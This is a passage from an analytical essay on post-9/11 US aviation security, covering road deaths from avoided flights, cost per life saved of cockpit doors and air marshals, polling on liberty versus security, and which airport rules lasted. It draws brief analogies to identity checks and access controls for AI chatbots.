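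They estimated the loss at 3.2 million round trips in the fourth quarter of 2002. At an average fare of $408, that comes to $1.3 billion, of which the airlines would have kept about $1.1 billion after taxes. For comparison, the airlines' trade association said the attacks themselves had cost $10.1 billion in revenue in the same quarter of 2001.

However, 3.2 million trips is 6.3 per cent (the study's unrounded estimate) of about 51 million. At 2.7 flights per trip, 51 million trips is close to a quarter's traffic for the whole country. The estimate therefore seems to apply the effect to every airport for three months, although most of the busiest ones started screening only at the end of December. The $1.1 billion is better read as the cost of one quarter with screening everywhere than as the actual loss in late 2002.

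### Fear and inconvenience in late 2001

Baggage screening reached airports at different times, while fear spread across the country at once, so researchers can separate their effects. They can't do this by studying only the months right after the attacks. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that people then "were either afraid to fly, or they were discouraged by the security hassles".

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that people are especially afraid of "dread risks", unlikely events that kill many people at once. Bower reports in *9/11’s Fatal Road Toll* that Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years. Gigerenzer extended the analysis to a full year in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006).

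Other researchers used different baselines. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon allowed for weather, road conditions and long-term trends. They published their final estimates in 2009. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan worked from the trend in road deaths between 2000 and the first eight months of 2001. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes their estimate in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*.

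| Estimate | Period | Extra road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer, 2004 | October to December 2001 | 353 |
| Sivak and Flannagan, 2004 | October to December 2001 | 1,018 |
| Blalock and colleagues, 2009 | Late 2001 | 327 a month |
| Gigerenzer, 2006 | October 2001 to September 2002 | About 1,600 |
| Blalock and colleagues, 2009 | Until the effect faded | Up to 2,300 |

Even Gigerenzer's lower figure exceeds the number of people who died on the four aircraft. But estimates for the same three months differ by a factor of almost three, depending on how many deaths the researchers expected without the attacks. Blalock and colleagues' total also changed, from 1,200 in a 2005 draft to about 2,170 in another version and up to 2,300 in the published article.

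It is also unclear how many of these people died because someone drove instead of flying. Sivak and Flannagan found that most of the extra deaths happened on local roads and that pedestrians and cyclists suffered disproportionately. That isn't what one would expect if travellers had simply replaced long flights with long drives. Blalock and colleagues attributed only about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths they estimated to extra miles driven.

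Stress could account for some of the rest. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes research by the psychologist Alexander Rothman and colleagues, who found that road deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region around New York. But driving increased most in states with more highway per inhabitant, and deaths tended to rise where driving did, including far from New York. The national road death rate hardly changed in the first 20 days after the attacks, although less severe injuries increased.

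Attacks in other countries had different effects. After bombs on four trains in Madrid killed 191 people in 2004, rail travel fell briefly, but road traffic fell too, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cycles of Dread*. After the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more. Cyclist casualties rose by 15 per cent over six months, with no detectable rise in car accidents. Fear of one kind of transport therefore seems to increase driving only where driving is the convenient alternative.

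### From lost trips to road deaths

To estimate the deaths caused by baggage screening alone, Blalock and colleagues used their finding from the aftermath of the attacks that there were 15 more road deaths for every million fewer boardings. A boarding is one passenger getting on one flight, and the average round trip involved 2.7 boardings.

- Lost round trips: 3.2 million
- Lost boardings: 3.2 million × 2.7 ≈ 8.6 million
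- Extra road deaths: 8.6 × 15 ≈ 129

The figure of 15 looks too high for this purpose. It implies about 40 deaths per million round trips. American roads at the time had roughly 1.5 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles, so each lost trip would have to add about 2,700 miles of driving to match that rate. The median round trip in the data was only about 2,430 miles, and baggage screening had a larger effect on short trips. Some people also stayed at home or shared a car. The 15 may well include deaths from stress in late 2001, which baggage screening wouldn't cause.

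A more cautious calculation starts from the miles driven. If half of the 3.2 million travellers drove alone on 800-mile round trips, they would add 1.28 billion miles and about 19 expected deaths. If all of them drove 1,500 miles, the expected deaths would be about 72. Some deaths are very likely on any reasonable assumptions, but 129 is probably near the top of the range for one quarter.

People often repeat a larger figure, that airport security causes 500 extra road deaths a year. Schneier took his version from a book by John Mueller and Mark Stewart, who cited the 2007 study, but that study gives no annual figure. The 500 may come from multiplying 129 by four, which gives 516. Mueller and Stewart also counted the loss for every year from 2002 to 2011 and valued it at $32 billion, although Blalock and colleagues couldn't measure any effect after March 2003.

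Whether baggage screening was worthwhile depends largely on which estimate of road deaths is used. If screening caused 129 road deaths in total, it would save lives overall by preventing one bombing of an airliner carrying 230 people, as TWA Flight 800 was. If it caused 516 every year, it would have to prevent more than two such bombings a year, and nobody had bombed an airliner inside the United States in the decade before 2001.

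### What cockpit doors and air marshals cost per life saved

Reinforced cockpit doors take up none of the passengers' time, so they give nobody a reason to drive. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared the doors with air marshals in 2008, using this formula:

Cost per life saved = annual cost ÷ (share of risk removed × yearly deaths expected without the new measures)

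They assumed that without the new measures, an attack like that of September 2001 would happen once every ten years and kill about 3,000 people, or 300 a year on average. They credited better intelligence, policing and airport checks with removing half of that risk. They divided the other half equally among cockpit doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, or one-sixth of the total each. But they assumed a marshal would be on only one in ten of the flights hijackers might choose, and reduced the marshals' share accordingly.

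| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of risk removed | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Expected lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

The marshals' cost includes $195 million in revenue that airlines lost by giving them free seats. American regulators usually accept a safety measure if it costs no more than $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The doors easily meet that standard, but the marshals do not. Stewart and Mueller also point out that the money could buy other things, such as smoke alarms, which save a life for about $200,000.

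Nobody knows how much of the risk each measure removes, so dividing it equally is a guess. The paper acknowledges this and tests other values. The doors would still pass if they removed only 1.33 per cent of the risk. Even if marshals were the only measure that worked, and stopped every hijacking on the flights they joined, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

The assumed rate of one attack a decade is just as uncertain, but only a large error would change the conclusion about marshals. With the other assumptions unchanged, marshals would cost as little as $10 million per life saved only if the country would otherwise suffer 18 such attacks every decade. The doors would still pass, at $8 million per life saved, if the country would otherwise suffer only one a century.

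Deterrence is a better argument for marshals. If marshals flew on one in ten flights, chosen at random, a group that planned to hijack four aircraft would have about a one in three chance of meeting a marshal on at least one, which might make it choose another target. Stewart and Mueller reply that nobody has demonstrated such an effect and that marshals cover too few flights for it to be large. By the time of their report, marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism.

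The analysis also leaves out bombs, and its main results count only deaths. It cites research suggesting that the economic benefits of security are worth about as much as the lives saved, but that raising taxes to pay for security roughly doubles its cost, so the two adjustments cancel out. A locked cockpit door can also protect an attacker, as it did in 2015 when a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people.

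A later paper by Stewart and Mueller in the *Journal of Transportation Security* supports the verdict on marshals. They found that marshals and behaviour detection officers, who watch passengers for suspicious conduct, failed the test at a combined cost of nearly $1.3 billion a year, while PreCheck and dogs passed. Ohio State University's Mershon Center, summarising another of their books, puts the reduction in risk from marshals at only 0.2 per cent. Stewart and Mueller share responsibility for the doubtful figure of 500 road deaths, but their case against marshals doesn't depend on it.

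### Users who leave a restricted AI model

If access to the leading AI models became burdensome, some users would move to services with weaker checks or to open-weight models. A traveller who drives instead of flying takes on much of the extra danger personally, but when an AI user switches, the danger to others depends on who that user is. Most users are harmless and would only get somewhat worse results, though a company looking for flaws in its own software might find fewer with a weaker model. An attacker who switched to an open-weight model would escape the provider's monitoring but might also get worse help.

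Air travel fell most on short routes, where driving was a good substitute. This suggests that AI users would be most likely to switch to open-weight models for tasks those models do nearly as well, and least likely to switch for tasks that only a frontier model can do. Access controls would then work best for the newest and most dangerous capabilities, until open-weight models caught up.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 only hint at whether people switch AI services. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, so losing the first didn't force her to use another service. The federal investigators' mock plots also suggest that an attacker who can get help from a mainstream chatbot has little reason to leave it. Neither case shows how many ordinary users go elsewhere when a provider adds a check. There may be no AI study that measures this as well as Blalock and colleagues did for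 airports.

A developer could run such a study by introducing identity checks in some countries before others and comparing the number of active users. Business customers who had already proved their identity could serve as a comparison group, as connecting passengers did in the airport study. The developer would still struggle to find out where the missing users had gone, because people who run a downloaded model don't have to tell anyone. Blalock and colleagues had a similar problem. They couldn't track the missing passengers, so they inferred from the short trips that many had driven.

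How a check works may affect how many users leave. By the end of 2003, seven airports had put their explosives-detection machines behind the check-in desks, where screening didn't delay passengers. The 2007 study assumed, without testing this, that these airports lost no travellers, which is reasonable if the delay put people off. AI companies can likewise use software to inspect conversations in the background. Asking users for a passport and making them wait for approval would be more like the baggage queue, and would probably drive more of them away.

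## Public support for trading liberty for security after 2001

Some travellers who disliked the new airport checks drove instead. They could also have pressed Congress, as voters, to loosen the rules. Polls showed that the public's willingness to give up liberties for security fell well below its 2001 peak, but the TSA and the watchlists stayed, and in 2006 Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring powers permanent.

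### Three questions and three levels of support

Pollsters were already asking before the 2001 attacks whether curbing terrorism would make it "necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties". In April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing, 53 per cent of those with an opinion told the Los Angeles Times that it would. The Pew Research Center later asked the same question and got 32 per cent in both March 1996 and April 1997.

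A few weeks after the September attacks, 55 per cent of Americans saw a need to give up some liberties for safety, according to Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009). The share fell to 40 per cent by January 2007 and 27 per cent in 2009. These percentages count people with no opinion in the total, so they aren't exactly comparable with those from the 1990s. Even so, the willingness to give up liberties took about eight years to fade after 2001, compared with less than a year after the Oklahoma City bombing.

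Support then recovered somewhat. *Ten Years After 9/11* (Heimlich, 2011) reports that in August 2011, 40 per cent thought it necessary to sacrifice some liberty and 54 per cent did not. The 2009 result may have been unusually low, or the attempted bombing near Detroit that December may have revived some of the fear.

Gallup asked respondents whether the government should take all necessary steps against terrorism "even if it means your basic civil liberties would be violated", or stop short of violating them. Carlson (2002), in *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising*, reports that 47 per cent chose the first option in January 2002 and 33 per cent did so that September. Newser's *One in Four Would Trade Rights for Security* puts the figure at about 25 per cent after Osama bin Laden's death in 2011, and The Week's *Two-thirds of Americans say the war on terror shouldn't trump civil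 liberties* gives a later result of 30 per cent.

The third series comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. *Civil liberties and security* (2021) found that 54 per cent of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, down from nearly two-thirds in 2011. America's New Majority Project cites a more recent AP-NORC figure of 48 per cent.

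| Pollster | Statement | Soon after the attacks | Around 2011 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | The average person will have to give up some civil liberties | 55% | 40% | – |
| Gallup | The government should take all steps, even if they violate your basic liberties | 47% | About 25% | 30% |
| AP-NORC | It is sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms | – | Nearly two-thirds | 54%, then 48% |

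Around the tenth anniversary of 9/11, the share of Americans willing to trade liberty for security was a quarter, two-fifths or nearly two-thirds, depending on the poll. Each figure is hard to interpret without the wording of the question, but the overall decline is more reliable because all three series ended lower than they started.

Republicans account for much of the fall. The decline Pew recorded between 2007 and 2009 was especially sharp among them, and in the AP-NORC series their figure dropped from 69 per cent in 2011 to 46 per cent in 2021, while the figure for Democrats changed little. The change of president in 2009 can't be the whole explanation, because a Democrat was in the White House in both 2011 and 2021.

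### Fear of attack and trust in government

Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, studied who was willing to trade liberty for security. They surveyed 1,488 people by calling random telephone numbers between November 2001 and January 2002, according to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002). By then the anthrax letters had added to the fear, and 84 per cent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about another attack. On the main questions, respondents had to choose between a security measure and the liberty they would give up for it, with no middle option.

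Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, but that people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security. Fear of another attack made little difference among people with little trust in the government, and more among those who trusted it to use its new powers well.

In one analysis of the survey, people who felt no threat and never trusted the government would choose the liberty side about 67 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 50 per cent for people who felt threatened and always trusted the government. The analysis controlled for patriotism, ideology and other traits, and the interaction between threat and trust was not statistically significant. The separate effects of threat and trust are therefore better established than the claim that each strengthens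 the other's effect.

Public willingness to give up liberties in late 2001 depended on an unusual and temporary surge of trust in government, as well as on fear. About 30 per cent of Americans trusted the government most or all of the time in March 2001, 65 per cent did just after the attacks, and 49 per cent did by December. The figure was back to about 30 per cent by late 2004, according to the Independent Institute's review of a later book by Davis. *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*, by Davis and Silver, followed respondents until 2004 and found that the link between fear and willingness to give up liberties also weakened.

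### How support changed with the measure

Even in those first months, Davis and Silver's respondents rejected most of the specific powers they were asked about. Nearly 55 per cent opposed broader government powers in general if they limited constitutional protections. Opposition rose to 66 per cent for monitoring phone calls and email, 77 per cent for searching suspected terrorists without a warrant, 82 per cent for racial profiling and 92 per cent for investigating non-violent protesters.

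A general question lets people imagine that the loss of liberty will be small or will fall on someone else, which is harder when the question names the measure and the right it infringes. But specific questions didn't always reduce support. Seventy-one per cent wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, 60 per cent would have stopped schoolteachers from criticising anti-terrorism policy in class, and 54 per cent backed a national identity card. The first two measures would have applied to few respondents, and carrying a card may have seemed a minor burden.

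Corning and Singer, in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*, reviewed more than 100 surveys and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about specific measures. They found that people defend civil liberties more strongly in the abstract than when a pollster describes a particular measure against terrorism. The polling firm Harris, for example, introduced its list as powers for "dealing with people suspected of terrorist activity", and got much higher support than Davis and Silver did:

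| Measure | September 2001 | Lowest reading | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger document and security checks for travellers | 93% | 81% (2005) | 84% (2006) |
| Secure identification for access to government and business computer systems | 84% | 75% (2003) | 76% (2004) |
| A national ID system | 68% | 56% (2004) | 64% (2006) |
| Monitoring of internet discussions | 63% | 50% (2004) | 62% (2006) |
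| Monitoring of mobile phones and email | 54% | 36% (2004) | 52% (2006) |

The two sets of results are consistent if people judge a measure mainly by whom it will burden. Pew tested this in August 2002 by giving half its sample a slightly different question. Thirty-three per cent favoured government monitoring of "personal telephone calls and e-mails", but only 22 per cent did when the question said "your personal telephone calls and e-mails". Corning and Singer conclude that people care less about privacy in general than about keeping their own information private.

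In every round, identity checks on the Harris list were more popular than the monitoring of private communications. If that ranking still holds, voters would probably accept a rule requiring AI users to prove who they are more readily than one letting the government read their chatbot conversations. But the questions are more than twenty years old, and a secure login for an office computer is a much smaller imposition than showing a passport to use a chatbot at home.

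### Why the rules outlasted the support

In May 2001, 33 per cent of Americans said they would give up some personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism. The figure rose to 71 per cent after the attacks and had fallen to 54 per cent by May 2006, still above its level before the attacks.

Most people also felt they had lost little. In February 2006, 63 per cent told Harris that anti-terrorism programmes had taken away only a little of their own privacy or none at all, while 14 per cent said they had lost a great deal or quite a lot. FOX 5 NY's *Terrorism fears in US have eased since 9/11* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 Gallup poll, 64 per cent said the attacks had permanently changed how Americans live, but only 28 per cent said this of their own lives. For most people, the inconvenience was queuing at the airport a few times a year. People whom the government wrongly listed or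 detained suffered far more, but they were too few to decide an election.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2026, 71 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans said tighter airport security had been worth the disruption, according to The Standard's *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). Only 23 per cent supported replacing federal screeners with private contractors, while 48 per cent were opposed. By contrast, 65 per cent opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor Americans' electronic communications without a warrant. The 2008 law that allowed such monitoring lapsed in June 2026, though the administration has asked Congress to restore it. Public opinion may therefore have some influence on which powers survive, although this one lasted eighteen years.

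Politicians had a further reason to leave the rules alone because public opinion could reverse within weeks. Fewer Americans put civil liberties first after the London bombings of July 2005, and again after the police stopped a plot against transatlantic flights in August 2006. Support for more surveillance cameras rose from 59 per cent just before the London attack to 70 per cent a year after it. This increased the fear of blame that helps to keep the TSA open, because a member of Congress who relaxed a rule in a quiet period could not count on the public to hold the same view after an attack.

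### What voters think of AI before any large attack

AI was a major issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed building a data centre in their own community. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations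 ahead* (2026).

These results show that the issue matters to voters, but they are a poor guide to which rules people would want after an attack. Someone can call AI a major factor and still vote mainly on prices or on the president. Much of the opposition to data centres concerns their use of electricity and water, and people worried about their power bills may have no view on whether a chatbot should check its users' identity or refuse to discuss viruses. A poll that made people choose between identity checks and limits on development, and stated the drawbacks of each as Davis and Silver did, would be far more useful.

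Still, the restrictions voters passed fall on the industry, not its users. Enough bans on data centres could slow the training of larger models, though a ban doesn't itself limit capabilities. Some politicians already connect opposition to data centres with limits on AI. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. Other members of the new Congress want to ban superintelligence.

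In 2001, people complained about flight delays and aircraft noise, but no national movement wanted less air travel. The attacks made people afraid of something they otherwise valued, and passenger searches were meant to make it safe again. By the time of an AI-assisted attack, by contrast, many voters would already want less AI, or at least fewer data centres. Opponents of data centres could present the attack as another reason to stop the industry's growth, and a politician who proposed a limit on AI models would find many voters already sympathetic.

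Low trust in government could have the same effect. In the 2026 Gallup poll, 55 per cent were confident in the government's ability to protect people from terrorism, down from 88 per cent shortly after September 2001. The figure was 78 per cent among Republicans and 29 per cent among Democrats. If Davis and Silver are right, people who distrust the government will be reluctant to hand over personal details even when they are frightened. They might prefer a limit on what models can do to an identity check, because the limit would not require those details.

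But trust in government was also low in early 2001, and it more than doubled after the attacks. A large enough attack could raise trust again, although the parties are now so divided that it might not rise among supporters of the opposition. Voters could also support both identity checks for users and limits on models, and the Harris results suggest that checks would start out popular.

Public opinion therefore weakens the first part of the prediction but does not overturn it. Identity checks remain likely, but a lasting limit on AI models seems more plausible in 2026 than a lasting limit on airliners did in 2001. The third part, that the state will protect the industry, looks even weaker, because bailing out AI companies would anger many of the voters who had just tried to keep those companies out of their towns.

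The fourth part, that the rules will outlast the fear, could depend on how often people notice the rules. Most Americans told Harris pollsters that they had lost little privacy, and someone who verified their identity once and then used a chatbot as before would probably forget about the check. A daily check would remind people of the burden far more often than an airport queue does, and politicians might then find it safer to relax the rule than to defend it.

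## Which airport rules lasted and which were withdrawn

American officials have withdrawn several of the airport rules they introduced after 2001, including the one that made passengers take off their shoes. The table lists ten well-known measures. They aren't a representative sample, so the share that lasted may be different for airport rules in general.

| Measure | Start and trigger | Status in late 2026 | Reason for any change |
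|---|---|---|---|
| Only ticketed passengers at the gate | September 2001, the attacks | In force, with exceptions for some visitors | Convenience |
| Ban on knives | September 2001, the attacks | In force | The TSA dropped a 2013 plan to allow small ones |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | November 2001, the attacks | In force; new aircraft also need a second barrier | Pilots sometimes open the main door in flight |
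| Explosives screening of all checked bags | November 2001, the attacks | In force | – |
| Shoe removal | Random checks from December 2001, after a shoe bomb; compulsory from August 2006 | Ended July 2025 | New administration, which cited better equipment |
| Ban on lighters | 2004, the same shoe bomb | Ended August 2007 | Confiscating them distracted screeners |
| Ban on nearly all liquids | August 2006, a plot against transatlantic flights | Ended after about six weeks | Probably the strain on travellers and airlines |
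| 100 ml limit on liquids | September 2006, the same plot | In force in the US, lifted at some British and EU airports | New scanners |
| Full-body scanners | 2008; faster rollout after the Detroit bomb attempt of 2009 | In use | – |
| Quiet Skies surveillance | 2010, soon after the Detroit attempt | Ended June 2025 | New administration, which called it political and useless |

### Shoes

On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid, a British man flying from Paris to Miami, tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes. Passengers and crew overpowered him. The next day, according to a TSA timeline, the FAA ordered airlines to add random shoe inspections. Screeners at first asked passengers to take off their shoes voluntarily, but removal became compulsory in August 2006. Philadelphia International Airport's *A Look at How Airport Security Has Evolved Post 9-11* attributes that change to intelligence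 about a continuing threat, so Reid's attempt was not the only reason for the rule.

The TSA made exceptions to the shoe rule long before dropping it. It exempted children aged 12 and under in 2011 and passengers aged 75 and over in 2012. Members of PreCheck, its programme for vetted travellers, have been able to keep their shoes on since 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the requirement nationwide on 8 July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt. The TSA promised more "hospitality" and shorter waits in *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Noem said a pilot programme had shown that the agency had the equipment to keep flights safe, but officers could still ask some travellers to take their shoes off.

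The department's inspector general soon challenged the claim about equipment. His staff ran undercover tests at checkpoints and questioned whether the technology was ready for the new policy, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says he found that most of the TSA's full-body scanners can't scan shoes. Noem's office had known of the problem since 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the announcement.

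Noem's department then restricted a key finding to 13 named people, none of them in the TSA's leadership, so the managers responsible for the checkpoints couldn't see it. Noem later told Congress that the TSA had carried out all the audit's recommendations, but the inspector general wrote in March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. A spokesperson denied that she had ignored the findings. Because the results are classified, outsiders can't judge how large the gap is.

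In April 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring back the shoe requirement and called its removal a "reckless act", according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). Noem, who introduced the new policy, had left office the month before. In September Yamat still described the requirement as ended. The new policy had so far remained in place despite a damaging audit and Noem's departure, probably because travellers liked it and nobody had since attacked a flight with a shoe bomb.

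### Liquids

In August 2006, British authorities said they had stopped a plot to destroy seven transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives hidden in drinks bottles. The TSA immediately banned nearly all liquids, gels and aerosols from the cabin. Fortune (2025) reports that the ban strained airlines' baggage systems as more travellers checked their bags.

About six weeks later the TSA began to allow small containers in a single clear bag. An archived TSA (2006) web page announced the change as "New Measures Allow Travel-Size Quantities". The limit was looser than the total ban but stricter than the rules before that August, under which passengers could carry full-sized bottles. The maximum is now 3.4 ounces, or 100 ml, per container.

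The limit on liquids remained for years because ordinary X-ray machines couldn't reliably detect liquid explosives. Computed tomography (CT) scanners can detect both solid and liquid explosives, and they build a three-dimensional image of a bag that staff can examine layer by layer. An airport that lifts the limit still scans every bag with these machines, so it has replaced a restriction on passengers with a better search.

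Britain has quickly relaxed its rules on liquids. Baker reports in *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026* that passengers at all UK airports can now leave liquids in their bags, and that Heathrow, Edinburgh and Birmingham let them carry up to two litres.

Progress in the European Union has been less steady. Three Dutch airports, including Schiphol, relaxed their rules after installing CT scanners, then restored the 100 ml limit on 1 September 2024. They were following new European Commission guidelines, and the level of threat had not changed (Adams 2024, *Schiphol, Rotterdam The Hague, and Eindhoven Airports Reinstate 100ml Liquid Limit*). According to DW, the EU later approved scanners that could detect liquid explosives reliably enough, but left each airport to decide whether and when to change its rule.

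Even airports with the right machines can take years to lift the limit. Shannon, in Ireland, installed its scanners in 2021 but kept the limit until an upgrade in 2026, according to The Clare Herald's *Hand luggage rules and 100ml liquid limit lifted at Shannon*. Journal de l'économie's *Pourquoi certains voyageurs ne sortent plus leurs liquides au contrôle de sécurité* reports that Frankfurt had the new systems in 40 of its roughly 190 security lanes, but passengers still had to obey the limit because they couldn't know which lane they would be sent to. Prague allowed two litres only in the terminal for flights within the Schengen area, according to iDNES.cz's *Konec malých lahviček*. Su (2026) notes in *Valiz hazırlarken dikkat! Uçak yolculuğunda 100 ml kuralı değişiyor* that many other European airports still applied the old rule in August 2026.

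The United States is further behind. *TSA Won't Drop Liquid Rule Anytime Soon* (McCarthy, 2024) cites an estimate that the TSA will keep the limit until at least 2040 because it has so many scanners to replace at about 430 airports. In July 2025 Noem said she was "questioning" the rule (Washington Examiner, *New airport scanners are better at spotting liquid explosives*). The rule was still in force in September 2026, when officials said some PreCheck members might soon be able to bring full water bottles through security (CBS News, *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*).

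### The plan to allow small knives

In early March 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, announced that passengers could soon carry folding knives with blades shorter than 2.36 inches and no more than half an inch wide. The plan also covered hockey sticks and golf clubs, according to *TSA drops plans to allow passengers to carry small knives and bats* (Straw, 2013). AKTI (2013), a knife industry trade group, says the plan would have brought the American list of prohibited items into line with the international one.

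Pistole argued that the agency was looking for the wrong things. He told a House hearing that month that people plotting against the United States since 2001 had tried to smuggle non-metallic explosives onto aircraft. He said of small knives, "These are not things that terrorists are intending to use" (Venteicher (2013), in *TSA rethinks its approach to airline safety*). Screeners were confiscating about 2,000 of these knives a day, and he wanted that time spent on greater threats.

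Flight attendants, airlines and members of both parties opposed the plan. The House Homeland Security Committee's senior Democrat complained that the TSA had not consulted the people the plan would affect (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Thompson Statement on TSA Announcement Keeping Knives Prohibited Onboard Planes*, 2013). On 22 April, three days before the change was due, the agency postponed it to hear from an advisory committee (Lowy, *Feds delay policy to allow small knives on planes*, 2013). In May, 145 House members signed a letter against it. Security Magazine reported that Pistole was still defending the idea on 2 June, but he dropped it three days later.

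The two sides were mostly arguing about different dangers. Pistole said small knives couldn't enable terrorists to crash an aircraft, presumably because the cockpit doors were now locked, and New Jersey 101.5's *TSA Drops Plan to Allow Small Knives on Planes* doesn't report any opponent disproving this. But a locked cockpit doesn't protect flight attendants from a passenger with a knife, and they would have faced that risk at work every day. The main beneficiaries would have been about 730,000 people a year who each kept a pocketknife, few of whom would write to Congress about it.

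Congress banned lighters three years after Reid's attempt but left out matches, which he had used. The TSA soon complained that confiscating some 22,000 lighters a day kept screeners from looking for guns and bombs, much as Pistole later argued about knives. In October 2006 Congress allowed the agency to lift the ban, and it did so in August 2007, according to Reason. The lighter ban seems to have had no defenders as determined as the flight attendants.

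The TSA had already loosened its ban on some sharp objects by 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. aviation security timeline* (2011). Officials can therefore sometimes relax a rule associated with the hijackings. The 2013 attempt may have failed because knives were too strong a reminder of how the hijackers carried out the attacks.

### Why rules last

The fear of blame that helps keep the TSA open may also protect individual rules, and the shoe rule gives this some support. Duckworth criticized Noem by name for relaxing it, although no attack had taken place, while it is hard to think of an official who suffered for keeping it for almost 19 years. But Noem made the change anyway, and the TSA didn't reverse it when she left. Fear of blame makes officials cautious, but they can still find a popular change worth the risk.

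New rules also accumulate because each plot exposes a different weakness. The Los Angeles Times' *Air travel timeline* (2011) dates the first full-body scanners to 2008, and the TSA introduced them faster after a passenger tried to detonate explosives in his underwear near Detroit in 2009. Sheldon Jacobson, a professor whose research helped shape PreCheck, told Yamat that any one layer of security can fail but that together the layers make a resilient system. That argument can be used to keep almost any rule, since even a weak layer adds something. Noem used it to justify dropping one, claiming that the other layers made shoe removal unnecessary. Having many layers therefore doesn't show whether a particular one is still needed.

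Organized interests matter most when a rule protects a particular group. Pilots, like flight attendants, have pressed for more security. Since August 2026, newly built airliners have needed a retractable gate to protect the flight deck when the main door is open, and the largest pilots' union wants the gates fitted to existing aircraft too. The TSA may have had its own interest in making passengers remove their shoes, because people paid about $78 for five years of PreCheck membership and one benefit was keeping their shoes on. There is no good evidence that this delayed the end of the shoe rule.

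The simplest explanation is that the threat continued. Reid, the liquid-bomb plotters and the Detroit bomber all tried to use explosives that a metal detector would miss, so there was good reason to keep searching for them. But the threat doesn't explain the details of the rules. A traveller can take a two-litre bottle through security at Heathrow for a flight to New York, but only 100 ml containers on the way back. Terrorists are no more likely to attack the return flight. The difference comes from scanners, software and regulators' decisions.

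### Higgs and the ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government power grows rapidly in a crisis and only partly shrinks back afterwards, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. Government power settles at a higher level than it would have reached without the crisis, because agencies and interest groups created in the emergency defend the new powers and the public gets used to them.

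Passengers had no limit on liquids before August 2006, then a total ban for six weeks, then a 100 ml limit for twenty years. Access to the gate has followed a similar path. In September 2026 the TSA launched Gateside, which again lets some people without tickets go to the gate, but they must already belong to PreCheck. They apply online one to three days ahead, show a REAL ID or another accepted document and go through screening, according to El Cronista's *TSA scales back airport access program that lets visitors reach gates* (2026).

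The TSA expanded Gateside, which lets non-travelers through airport security, from 13 airports to about 300, then cut it back to the original 13 in October, according to The Points Guy's *TSA pauses expansion of Gateside program that lets non-travelers through airport security* (2026). The agency gave no clear reason. Norfolk's airport learned of the cutback from complaints by people who couldn't apply, according to KSL's *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago*. At least 18 other airports run their own visitor pass programs, in which visitors go through the main checkpoint.

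Some emergency powers have disappeared almost entirely. The best example from aviation is the lighter ban, since passengers were allowed to carry lighters again. CAPPS II, the plan to give every passenger a risk score, never came into use. Outside aviation, the United States ended its rationing of consumer goods within two years of the end of the Second World War.

These cases don't refute Higgs, because his claim is about the overall power of government, not each separate rule. That also makes the claim hard to test, because measuring the ratchet in aviation would require estimating how much security the country would have had in 2026 without the attacks. Passenger numbers have grown, so the government or the airlines would have needed more screeners anyway. The more modest claim, that relaxing a rule often leaves part of it in place, is easier to check. It fits the liquids limit and gate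 access well, but not the lighter ban.

### What preceded a withdrawal

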